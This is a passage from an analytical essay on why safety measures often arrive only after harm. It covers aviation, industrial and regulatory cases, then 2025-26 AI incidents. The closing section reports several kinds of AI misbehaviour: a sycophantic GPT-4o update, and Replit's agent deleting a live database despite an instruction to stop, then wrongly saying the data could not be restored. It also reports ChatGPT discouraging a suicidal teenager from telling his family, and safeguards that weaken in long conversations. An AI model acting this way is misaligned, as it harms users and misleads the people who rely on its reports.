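People changed their behaviour quickly once they stopped believing that hijackers would negotiate. Passengers on the fourth plane, United 93, learned of the other attacks by phone and began to fight the hijackers at 9:57, just 71 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center.

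Airlines had to install reinforced cockpit doors within about 19 months of the 11 September attacks. Congress passed a law calling for the doors in November 2001, the FAA set a standard in January 2002, and airlines had to comply by 9 April 2003. By comparison, US railways took 12 years to install positive train control after Congress required it, although a cockpit door is much simpler to install.

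#### Germanwings flight 9525

The new cockpit doors created a danger, because a person alone inside could lock everyone else out. The designers had considered what would happen if a pilot collapsed alone in the cockpit, so crew members outside could enter an emergency code to open the door. But someone inside could block the code, which was meant to keep hijackers out if they forced a crew member to reveal it.

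On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, according to the *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) by BEA, the French air accident investigator. Lubitz ignored the door buzzer, calls on the interphone and several minutes of knocking. The plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

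This danger was also known, because in November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out the co-pilot and crashed the plane, killing 33 people. US airlines already partly addressed the danger by having a flight attendant enter the cockpit whenever one pilot left. European regulators could easily have known of this practice, but it is unclear whether they had considered and rejected it.

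Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit, and many did so almost immediately. In 2016, the agency let airlines assess the risks and decide whether to keep the rule. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped it in 2017. Critics of the rule argued that it did little for safety and created new risks, for example by keeping the cockpit door open longer.

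FlightGlobal reported that BEA did not recommend changing the doors, because it considered an attack from outside the cockpit a greater threat than a pilot inside it. This judgement is hard to check, since nobody can count the hijackings that locked doors have deterred. BEA's 11 recommendations focused on pilots' mental health. According to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*, private doctors knew that Lubitz was seriously ill but did not tell the authorities, and Lubitz hid his illness for fear of losing his licence. EU rules adopted in 2018 require airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying for the airline, and to give pilots access to a support programme.

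### How an assumption hides a mitigation

The designers at Bhopal seem to have assumed that a plant using MIC needed a large stock, AECL assumed that tested software was safe, and aviation officials assumed that hijackers wanted to live. Each assumption ruled out many measures at once. People who assume the tank is necessary will think of better valves and alarms, and asking them for more ideas will probably produce more of the same.

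Careful cost-benefit analysis doesn't solve this problem if it relies on the same assumption. Suppose a radiation machine gives 10,000 treatments a year and an overdose costs $10 million. If we read AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ as the chance of an overdose per treatment, a perfect interlock would save $1 a year, and leaving it out would be sensible. If the eleven machines had given about 300,000 treatments in total, the six overdoses would suggest a risk of about one in 50,000. The same interlock would then save about $2 million a year.

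Assumptions also affect how people interpret warnings, as Barry Turner's theory of incubation predicts. After the first overdose in Yakima, hospital staff looked for other causes of the patient's striped burns and even X-rayed her heating pad. They later said they had not suspected the machine because of AECL's claim about five orders of magnitude.

This explanation is easy to overuse, because after any accident we can invent an assumption that would have hidden the missing measure. It is more convincing when somebody wrote the assumption down beforehand, as AECL did in its fault tree and the FAA's analysts did in 1999. The evidence is weaker for Bhopal, where we mostly have to infer what the designers believed about storage. These cases were also selected for their bad outcomes. Engineers make thousands of assumptions that turn out to be right, and they could not finish a design if they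 questioned all of them equally.

### When "nobody thought of it" is an excuse

A company that has hurt people would usually rather look unimaginative than reckless, so we should be suspicious when it says that nobody could have thought of a measure. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* reports that in September 1984, less than three months before the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide safety inspectors at Institute, West Virginia, warned that water could leak into the methyl isocyanate tanks and start a runaway reaction. The Appeal is a charity that campaigns for the victims, but if its account is right, the company can't claim that the danger was unimaginable. The warning doesn't show that anyone had considered getting rid of the tanks.

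AECL's ignorance was partly its own doing. After the first overdose in Tyler, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether there had been others. By the physicist's account, AECL staff said they knew of none, although the company had investigated the injury in Hamilton the previous summer. FDA investigators found that AECL had no proper system for following up accident reports, so the staff may have believed what they told him.

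The opposite bias also exists. After a disaster, people who opposed a decision may exaggerate how clearly they warned against it, and lawyers for the victims have a strong incentive to believe them. So it matters a great deal whether any document from the 1970s records Munoz's objections to the tanks.

Those in charge may first consider a measure partway through a case, so it helps to ask when they did. AECL might plausibly say that it had not considered an independent check on the turntable before September 1985, but it could not say so for the last four overdoses.

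If courts punish companies only for ignoring warnings they received, a company may be safer legally if it never looks for hazards, because a search creates documents that plaintiffs can use. Holding companies responsible for whatever a reasonable search would have found removes this advantage. But judges and juries would then have to decide, after an accident, what a reasonable search would have found beforehand, and hindsight bias makes them bad at this.

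## How often action waits for harm: case collections and statistics

Famous accidents show that people can leave a safety measure unused for years, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. To find out, researchers have to count cases, including the ones that ended well. Some have counted how many options managers consider, or measured how much governments spend before and after disasters. Others have collected cases in which people acted late, acted early, or acted against a danger that may not have existed.

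### How many options managers consider

*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) analysed 356 decisions by medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, such as whether a hospital should buy a new scanner. Nutt interviewed the people involved and followed each decision for two years. In 63% of cases, managers settled on a solution early and looked at no others. They developed several options in fewer than 20% of cases, and those decisions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest.

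An air-conditioning company adopted another firm's idea for a solar heat pump, then spent eight years trying to make a single part. The chief executive never looked for a design without that part, and dropped the project only when energy prices fell. In Ohio, a state office looked for faster ways to process a growing backlog of benefit appeals. The director eventually discovered the cause by chance. A loophole had accidentally loosened the eligibility rules, and the legislature closed it.

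Nutt (2002), in *Why Decisions Fail*, draws on 400 decisions and estimates that two-thirds relied on failure-prone or questionable tactics. Some retellings make the results sound stronger. *Rethinking out of the box*, from the Swiss business school IMD, reports that over half of the decisions with a single alternative failed, but in Nutt's 1999 article the failure rate without several options was 44%.

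Nutt also used an unusual definition of success. He counted a decision as successful if the organisation put it into use and was still using it two years later, so a merger succeeded if the companies completed it. By this standard, a decision to install a safety valve that didn't work would be successful if the plant still had the valve two years later. The results therefore suggest that comparing options helps managers choose something their colleagues will accept, which may not be something that works.

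The gap in success rates is also uncertain. At most about 70 decisions involved several options, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 percentage points. Managers who had time to develop several options may also have faced easier decisions, and people who know that a decision failed may remember it as hastier than it was.

The finding that most managers looked at only one option is harder to explain away. In the simple search model, where option values are spread evenly between useless and ideal, looking at a second option improves the best one found by a sixth of that range on average. Stopping after one makes sense only if that gain isn't worth the effort of finding another, or if the manager has little at stake. Few of the decisions Nutt studied were mainly about safety, but it would be surprising if the same managers searched much more widely for safety measures.

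### Spending before and after disasters

Governments leave a clearer record because they publish what they spend. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* combines data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in about 3,100 US counties across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in property and crop damage. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

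The gap widened over time. The table gives federal spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness, without firefighting grants | Preparedness, with firefighting grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

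FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the shift came partly from public criticism. After the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had focused on the government's failure to help the victims, so the government improved disaster relief.

#### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide swings in the vote. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

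However, relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent on collective purposes such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore have been rewarding direct payments rather than relief in general, and most preparedness spending pays for public goods such as flood defences. Grants that help families raise their houses above flood level might be more popular, but the estimates for preparedness money paid to individuals are too imprecise to tell.

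#### What preparedness is worth

To estimate the return on preparedness, Healy and Malhotra looked at how damage in a county changed after the government spent more there. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles led to about 0.105% less damage in the next one. Spending over two cycles averaged $670 million and damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so each dollar saved about

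$$\frac{0.00105\times 47{,}000}{0.01\times 670}\approx 7.37$$

dollars in a single cycle. Adding the savings in later cycles, with allowance for interest and wear, brings the total to about $15.

Statistical uncertainty alone means the saving in one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund. If officials funded the best ones first, the next dollar would save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a newer estimate of $13 per dollar from the US Chamber of Commerce, but that estimate covers a broader set of costs.

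Even if the true return is only $5 rather than $15, the government was failing to fund a lot of worthwhile protection. Programmes to fund these mitigations already existed, so most of them had been considered but not adopted.

Harm did not reliably lead to prevention either. When damage in a county rose by 10%, relief there rose by about 0.7%, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. This is surprising because, until 1995, the government reserved some prevention money for places recently hit by a disaster. The comparison can't detect a nationwide increase in preparedness spending after a major disaster, but the table shows little sign of one before 2001.

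#### Later challenges

Gilens and colleagues object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not what voters want. In their own survey of 2,932 Americans in 2021, 69% would prioritise disaster prevention over relief, and 20% would prioritise relief. Prevention remained more popular than relief after people had read arguments for both sides. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others, so the support seems to extend beyond surveys.

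The survey asked mostly about prevention in general, and people often like an idea more than the particular dam or tax it requires. But the two sets of results are easy to reconcile. Voters may want prevention and still not reward it, either because they never hear about it or doubt it will work.

An experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year, supports the second explanation. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) describes how people chose between pairs of imaginary parliamentary candidates with different records on floods. They favoured candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. But when they also learned how well each candidate's efforts had worked, they valued effective preparedness about as much as effective relief. There was some evidence that they rewarded preparedness more after repeatedly seeing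 it succeed. An official who wants credit for a flood channel should probably show voters the damage the last flood would have done without it.

### Collections of late action

The best-known collection of ignored warnings comes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. Its first volume, published in 2001, contained 14 histories of hazards to health and the environment. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more, including leaded petrol, the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, second-hand tobacco smoke and the pesticide DDT. It concludes that in the historical health cases, people had more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

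The editors chose these cases with advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The agency does not present them as a random sample. Most are what the agency calls false negatives, in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. Many of the writers had been substantially involved in the subjects they wrote about, which gave them expert knowledge but may also have biased them.

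The agency did try to limit hindsight bias. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a news report on the 2001 volume, the agency asked the writers to judge each case by the "spirit of the times". This was sensible, but Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside what they knew when he asked them to do something similar.

The preface to the 2001 volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. If so, people had considered most of the missed measures but hadn't adopted them. But the way the cases were selected makes this result likely. A hazard that nobody had warned about couldn't qualify as an ignored early warning, so the collection can't show how often people fail to think of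 a measure at all.

The 2013 volume also covers hazards whose outcome was unclear when the editors chose them, such as nanotechnology and a possible link between mobile phones and brain tumours. These chapters could eventually be a better test than the historical ones of how often warnings are right, because the editors could not have chosen the cases by their outcome.

#### False alarms

A fair count has to include false alarms, because people who ignore warnings are sometimes right. The agency looked for false alarms to include in the 2001 volume but found none it considered strong enough. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched the science-policy literature for regulations that had been called false alarms. They found 88 and concluded that only four were false alarms. Hansen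 and Tickner returned to the question in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, whose editors conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to check but disputed the result, arguing that Hansen and colleagues had used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. If Cox is right, many of the other 84 cases belong in a third group, where nobody knows whether the regulation was necessary.

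Even if the figure of four is correct, it means only that critics were right about 5% of the regulations they complained about. The share of all precautionary regulations that are unnecessary could be higher. If governments had passed 2,000 precautionary rules and 400 were pointless, critics could still have picked 84 useful rules and only four pointless ones, particularly if they complained most about rules that were expensive for industry.

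Pointless rules can also be hard to identify. When a government bans a harmless chemical, people stop using it, and researchers lose the chance to observe that it does no harm. Most of the losses from such a ban are easy to overlook, unlike the victims that a missed danger eventually produces.

### Collections of early action

*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had taken specific steps against a severe problem decades in advance, whether or not the steps worked. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did the survey to find out whether current work on AI risk had precedents. It collected 20 leads by searching online, asking colleagues and offering a bounty. One researcher spent about half an hour on each lead and scored it out of 10.

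None of the cases was clearly prescient, and the average score was 5.6. Six seemed worth further study, including Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant microbes, work on encryption that quantum computers can't break, and preparations for solar storms that could damage power grids.

This is weak evidence that people rarely act in time, because AI Impacts was looking for something much more unusual. About two-thirds of each score depended on how many years ahead people had acted and how little feedback they had as they worked. Other points depended on whether the threat was new, the solution required a complex prediction, and most scientists were unconcerned. An engineer who fits a pressure valve to a new boiler because similar boilers have exploded would score badly on almost all of these, but has still acted in time.

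The scores are also very rough. More than half the cases could plausibly have been better examples than the best existing one, that of the physicist Leo Szilard. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and foresaw its use in explosives. In 1936, nine years before the first atomic bomb, the British Admiralty agreed to keep the patent secret.

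The most useful result is that people had enough feedback to help them prepare, even in cases where AI Impacts had at first expected very little. People preparing New Orleans for Hurricane Katrina, for instance, could learn from earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts suggests that people working on AI risk may also get more feedback than they expect, or that AI may be an unusual case.

#### Scientists and companies that regulate themselves

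The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers a related kind of early action, in which private individuals or companies agree to limit a risk with little government involvement. It finds that such cases are rare and describes six that somewhat resemble AI development. In one, Szilard and other physicists tried in 1939 to keep nuclear fission research from reaching Germany. In another, biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.

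Self-governance seems more likely when the risk is easy to see, the field is small, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it. It also seems more likely when the government looks ready to intervene, so some groups that governed themselves may have been trying to avoid regulation as well as harm. Governments usually intervened later anyway.

Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions matter. The collection also has the opposite problem from the European one. It starts with groups that acted, so it may miss dozens of small fields where the risk was obvious and scientists were supportive but nobody did anything.

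#### The case that societies do avert disasters

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) tries to explain a more encouraging record. Critics had predicted environmental disaster in the United States for decades, but no civilian technology had caused a catastrophe there. In the Three Mile Island accident, the worst in American nuclear power, the average dose to people living within 50 miles was less than 1% of what they receive each year from natural radiation. Thousands of experiments with recombinant DNA had caused no known health problems.

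Morone and Woodhouse considered whether the country had just been lucky, or whether the harm had yet to appear. They then examined how regulators had handled five risks: toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They had expected incompetence but found a surprisingly sensible, though incomplete, process. Regulators built in protections to limit the damage if something went wrong, erred on the side of caution, tested for dangers rather than waiting for accidents, and set priorities among possible risks.

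This strategy makes it less important to predict exactly what will go wrong. For example, a strong containment building around a reactor can protect the public from an accident that nobody foresaw. The strategy may therefore make up for the lack of some mitigations that nobody considered, as a smaller tank would have done at Bhopal.

Their conclusion depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Morone and Woodhouse mention that it took some 25 years to gather persuasive evidence about the harm from DDT, and even longer for lead and asbestos. Asbestos killed many Americans, but slowly and in scattered places, so it doesn't count. Limiting the study to the United States also favors their conclusion, because it excludes Bhopal, where the plant's parent company was American. Quite possibly, Americans were good at preventing sudden disasters but bad at preventing slow ones, in which case both this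 book and the European collection are largely right.

#### Contested successes

Some famous successes, such as the Montreal Protocol, are hard to classify as action before or after harm. In 1974, two scientists warned that chemicals in aerosol sprays could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere and cause millions of skin cancers. Governments agreed to limit these chemicals in the Protocol in 1987, two years after researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The benefits include avoiding 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to a UN estimate cited by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013). Governments acted 13 years after the warning and after clear damage to the ozone layer, but before most of the harm to people.

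The Year 2000 computer problem is even harder to classify, because successful preparation can make a real threat look like a false alarm (the preparedness paradox). The European Environment Agency named it as a possible false alarm to examine in future, while AI Impacts considered it as a possible example of foresight. AI Impacts gave it only 5.8 out of 10, partly because programmers could fix it without starting decades ahead.

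The spread of nuclear weapons raises a similar problem. In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reports that only ten countries have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 may have prevented the rest, or Kennedy may have been too pessimistic. If we count every predicted disaster that didn't happen as a success for prevention, we will give prevention the most credit where the forecasts were most alarmist.

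These collections also overlap. Szilard and Asilomar each appear in two of them, and Morone and Woodhouse also discuss recombinant DNA. Researchers looking for early action keep finding the same few events, either because there are few others or because these are the best known.

### Which disasters change policy

Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared the effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents on the US Congress, and found that disasters did more to change policy when an organised group of experts was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers formed such a group for earthquakes, and Congress responded partly by discussing how to reduce future damage. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

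Researchers at the London think tank Chatham House studied three crises to see what might follow a disaster caused by AI. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments rewrote the rules for banks. They could act quickly because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and every major economy was suffering in much the same way.

In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. It exploited a known software flaw with a fairly simple fix that victims had not applied. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but international rules changed little.

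The COVID-19 pandemic did far more harm than either, with over 7 million recorded deaths and probably at least 19 million in total, but it led to few lasting international arrangements for handling the next pandemic. This is strong evidence that disasters do not automatically bring good policy. Chatham House blames the failure on disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, and the World Health Organization's lack of enforcement power.

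Chatham House chose three crises with different kinds of response, and it already knew the results when it identified what mattered. With so few cases, many other differences between the crises could explain the responses just as well. A better test would be to predict now which kinds of AI crisis will lead to new rules, and check later.

#### Prepared plans and hasty ones

The clearest example of the value of a prepared plan involved no disaster. American officials drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, another group of industrial gases, years before other governments were willing to accept it. When the politics changed, negotiators had a text to work from, and they agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Chatham House recommends preparing similar drafts for AI, with the main obligations settled and separate parts that governments can adapt to whatever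 crisis occurs.

A crisis can also help if an institution is ready to use it. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to binding international agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave both sides a place to negotiate them.

But a plan prepared in advance can still be a bad one. Advocates had decades to prepare for the US law on automatic train braking, yet it covered many quiet lines where the cost was hard to justify. European regulators recommended a two-person cockpit rule within days of the Germanwings crash and soon relaxed it. People who prepare a measure early could use the time to work out where it is worth the money and what new risks it creates.

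A disaster can also draw money away from other dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government greatly increased its grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Its other spending on preparedness for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell by two-thirds, from $1.59 to $0.53 per person, which Healy and Malhotra attribute to the shift in priorities. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, after this spending had fallen, though more federal money might not have saved New Orleans.

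### The missing count

To know how often people act in time, we would need to count four kinds of case. Researchers have collected cases of three kinds, but each collection is incomplete.

| | The danger was real | The danger was absent or exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| People acted early | Morone and Woodhouse; AI Impacts; Center on Long-Term Risk | Hansen and colleagues |
| People did not act early | European Environment Agency | No comparable collection |

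The empty cell would contain warnings that people ignored and no harm followed. Without these cases, we can't tell how reliable a typical warning is, or how many a sensible manager should ignore.

Estimating how often people act too late also requires counting the hazards they dealt with in time. The European Environment Agency's 14 histories from 2001 and nine of its chapters from 2013 describe about 23 hazards, most of which people tackled too late. If people dealt with only 10 comparable hazards in time, they acted too late on about 70%; if they dealt with 200, they acted too late on about 10%. Both figures are consistent with the two volumes, because few people write histories of products that a company quietly made safe before selling them.

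A proper count would start with proposals instead of disasters. For example, researchers could take every safety measure proposed to a regulator in 1990, use documents from the time to judge which were feasible, and track when the regulator adopted each one and what happened where it did not. This would give a rate for unadopted mitigations.

Unconsidered mitigations would be harder to count, because nobody proposed them to the people in charge. Researchers would have to give outsiders only the information available in 1990, ask them to suggest measures, and check whether the regulator had ever considered each one. Nobody has published a general count of either kind, so the share of feasible mitigations that people adopt before anyone is harmed is unknown.

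## Mitigations added to AI systems after harm, and some added before

In 2025, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Replit, which makes a tool that writes software, both added safety measures within weeks of a damaging incident or a lawsuit. A company that can add a measure that fast could probably have added it sooner, but showing whether anyone there had thought of it takes evidence from before the incident. Some of that evidence is public, because the companies explained their actions and many of OpenAI's employees talked to reporters.

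### The sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

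The problem came from training. Companies train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, so the new score probably weakened the main one's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it added one afterwards. It also decided that a model's bad behaviour could block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

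The test was feasible earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Anthropic, a rival company, had developed one in 2022. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI was already working on its own test, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The test was therefore a mitigation that OpenAI had not adopted. This is almost certain because OpenAI admitted most of it within a week, even though the admission was embarrassing.

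OpenAI also considered holding back the update. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt wrong and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. But the automated tests looked good, and users who tried the new version liked it and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

The decision may have been reasonable if the testers often raised false alarms. Outsiders don't know the real figures, but suppose that 10% of updates have a serious problem, and that testers are uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. An update that made them uneasy would then have a 23% chance of a serious problem. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, that risk would justify a week of extra testing, though not necessarily abandoning the update.

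The version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. Some of these people might have had a crisis even without ChatGPT.

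In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate delusions. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This suggests that incentives were a bigger obstacle than a lack of ideas, since OpenAI knew how to make the chatbot less flattering but could lose customers by doing so.

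### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software company SaaStr, spent 12 days building an app with Replit's AI agent. Lemkin told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the app's live database. It then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the data were real but the app was only a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

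Replit had been using the same database for testing and for the live app, so a mistake during testing could destroy live data. Lemkin complained publicly on 18 July. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a statement quoted by The Stack that staff had begun to separate test and live databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

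Software engineers have kept test data and live data apart for decades, so the measure was feasible, and someone at Replit very likely knew of it. But Replit may not have considered it for this product. If the company deliberately chose a single database because it was simpler for beginners, separation was an unadopted mitigation. If it kept an old design without asking whether the design was still safe once an AI agent could change the data, separation was an unconsidered mitigation.

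The mitigation seems somewhat more likely to have been unadopted, since a company that can start such a change over a weekend has probably already done some of the work. NDTV reported that Masad promised a review of what had happened. Design documents from before July 2025 could settle the question.

Lemkin told the agent to stop making changes, but the agent could fail to follow that instruction. A separate database keeps live data out of the agent's reach even when the agent makes a mistake. The makers of the Therac-25 also relied on software to behave correctly when they could have made the dangerous action physically impossible.

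### Parental controls on ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged Adam from telling his family and gave him dangerous instructions, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They wanted the company to check users' ages, give parents control over children's accounts, and end conversations about methods of suicide, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

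On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI promised parental controls "soon" in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), and it released them 34 days later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off some features. If software detects signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parents if the danger seems acute.

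The lawsuit may have sped up this work, but it probably didn't start it. A week after the family sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described its efforts to help people in distress as "already underway". That claim is plausible because a company would struggle to design an alert system and train reviewers in 34 days. If it is true, OpenAI had considered some version of the measure before the lawsuit, though not necessarily before Adam's death.

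#### What OpenAI knew

The evidence for age checks is older. In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to plan a system that would keep out children under 13, as well as older minors without their parents' consent. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* gives a deadline of 30 September 2023 for putting it in place. OpenAI soon added a step asking about age and parental consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI had therefore not adopted a stronger age check for most users in 2025, though it almost certainly knew of this mitigation.

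But asking for a parent's consent is different from alerting a parent to an emergency. Many parents would have agreed to let a teenager use ChatGPT for homework, which is how Adam started using it.

OpenAI also knew about the danger. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested an earlier model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about suicide and eating disorders. Krueger told the New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". That doesn't mean anyone had considered this particular way of preventing it.

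By August 2025, OpenAI had staff who reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, and who could contact the police. It chose not to refer cases of self-harm to the police because it wanted to protect users' privacy, which is a serious concern. Alerting parents can also do harm, because some teenagers will stop asking for help if they expect their parents to find out, and some have parents who would make things worse.

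Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. But according to Tech Policy Press, the family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. Both accounts could be true if software scored the messages but nobody looked at the scores. In that case, OpenAI already had much of the technology for alerts and mainly lacked a process for acting on them.

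Parental alerts had probably been considered but not adopted by the time of the lawsuit. It is uncertain whether anyone had considered them by April, and internal documents from before then would be the best evidence.

#### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. The family's lawyers argue that the company should have tested for this. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4o, which passed all the tests about self-harm instructions that consisted of a single question, but only 73.5% of later tests that used several rounds of conversation. The later tests may also have asked harder questions, so length might not explain the whole difference.

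Of the mitigations in this case, testing longer conversations may be the most likely to have gone unconsidered. People who assume that a safeguard will work as well in the hundredth answer as in the first have no reason to test the hundredth. OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the weakness "over time", which fits this explanation. However, OpenAI had an early warning in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats during long conversations. Some people at OpenAI may have concluded that long conversations needed testing but failed to get the tests adopted.

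The family also alleges that OpenAI removed an existing safeguard. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's guidelines required it to refuse requests for self-harm content until May 2024, when OpenAI instructed it to support users in distress and not to end the conversation. OpenAI, however, says it had trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. OpenAI could have made the change to help users, because a flat refusal might leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. It could also have made it to keep people talking, as the family believes.

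OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In court, it argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if ChatGPT did not cause the death, the company could have neglected a mitigation worth adopting for other users.

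#### What happened in 2026

Parental controls only help families who use them. If a tenth of teenagers have linked accounts, and the system catches half of the emergencies among them, parents will receive an alert in 5% of all emergencies. The Raines' lawyers call the controls superficial, partly because parents have to find them and switch them on. The lawyers also claim that the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide, but this contradicts OpenAI's description.

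A later lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, almost seven months after the controls appeared. His parents allege that ChatGPT never alerted them, although Mathias had asked it about ending his life 23 days before his death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI designed the alerts for parents with linked accounts, so the problem was either that the measure was optional and the Habibs had not linked theirs, or that they had and the detection or review failed. In either case, OpenAI had already considered and adopted the mitigation.

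OpenAI has since made some protections automatic. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a version for anyone whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. This version was released in August 2026, almost three years after the Italian deadline for age checks. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out that parents still can't read their children's conversations and that OpenAI can't guarantee that every answer will be appropriate. It also reports that, in the same month, a New Mexico court ordered the social media company Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving chatbots.

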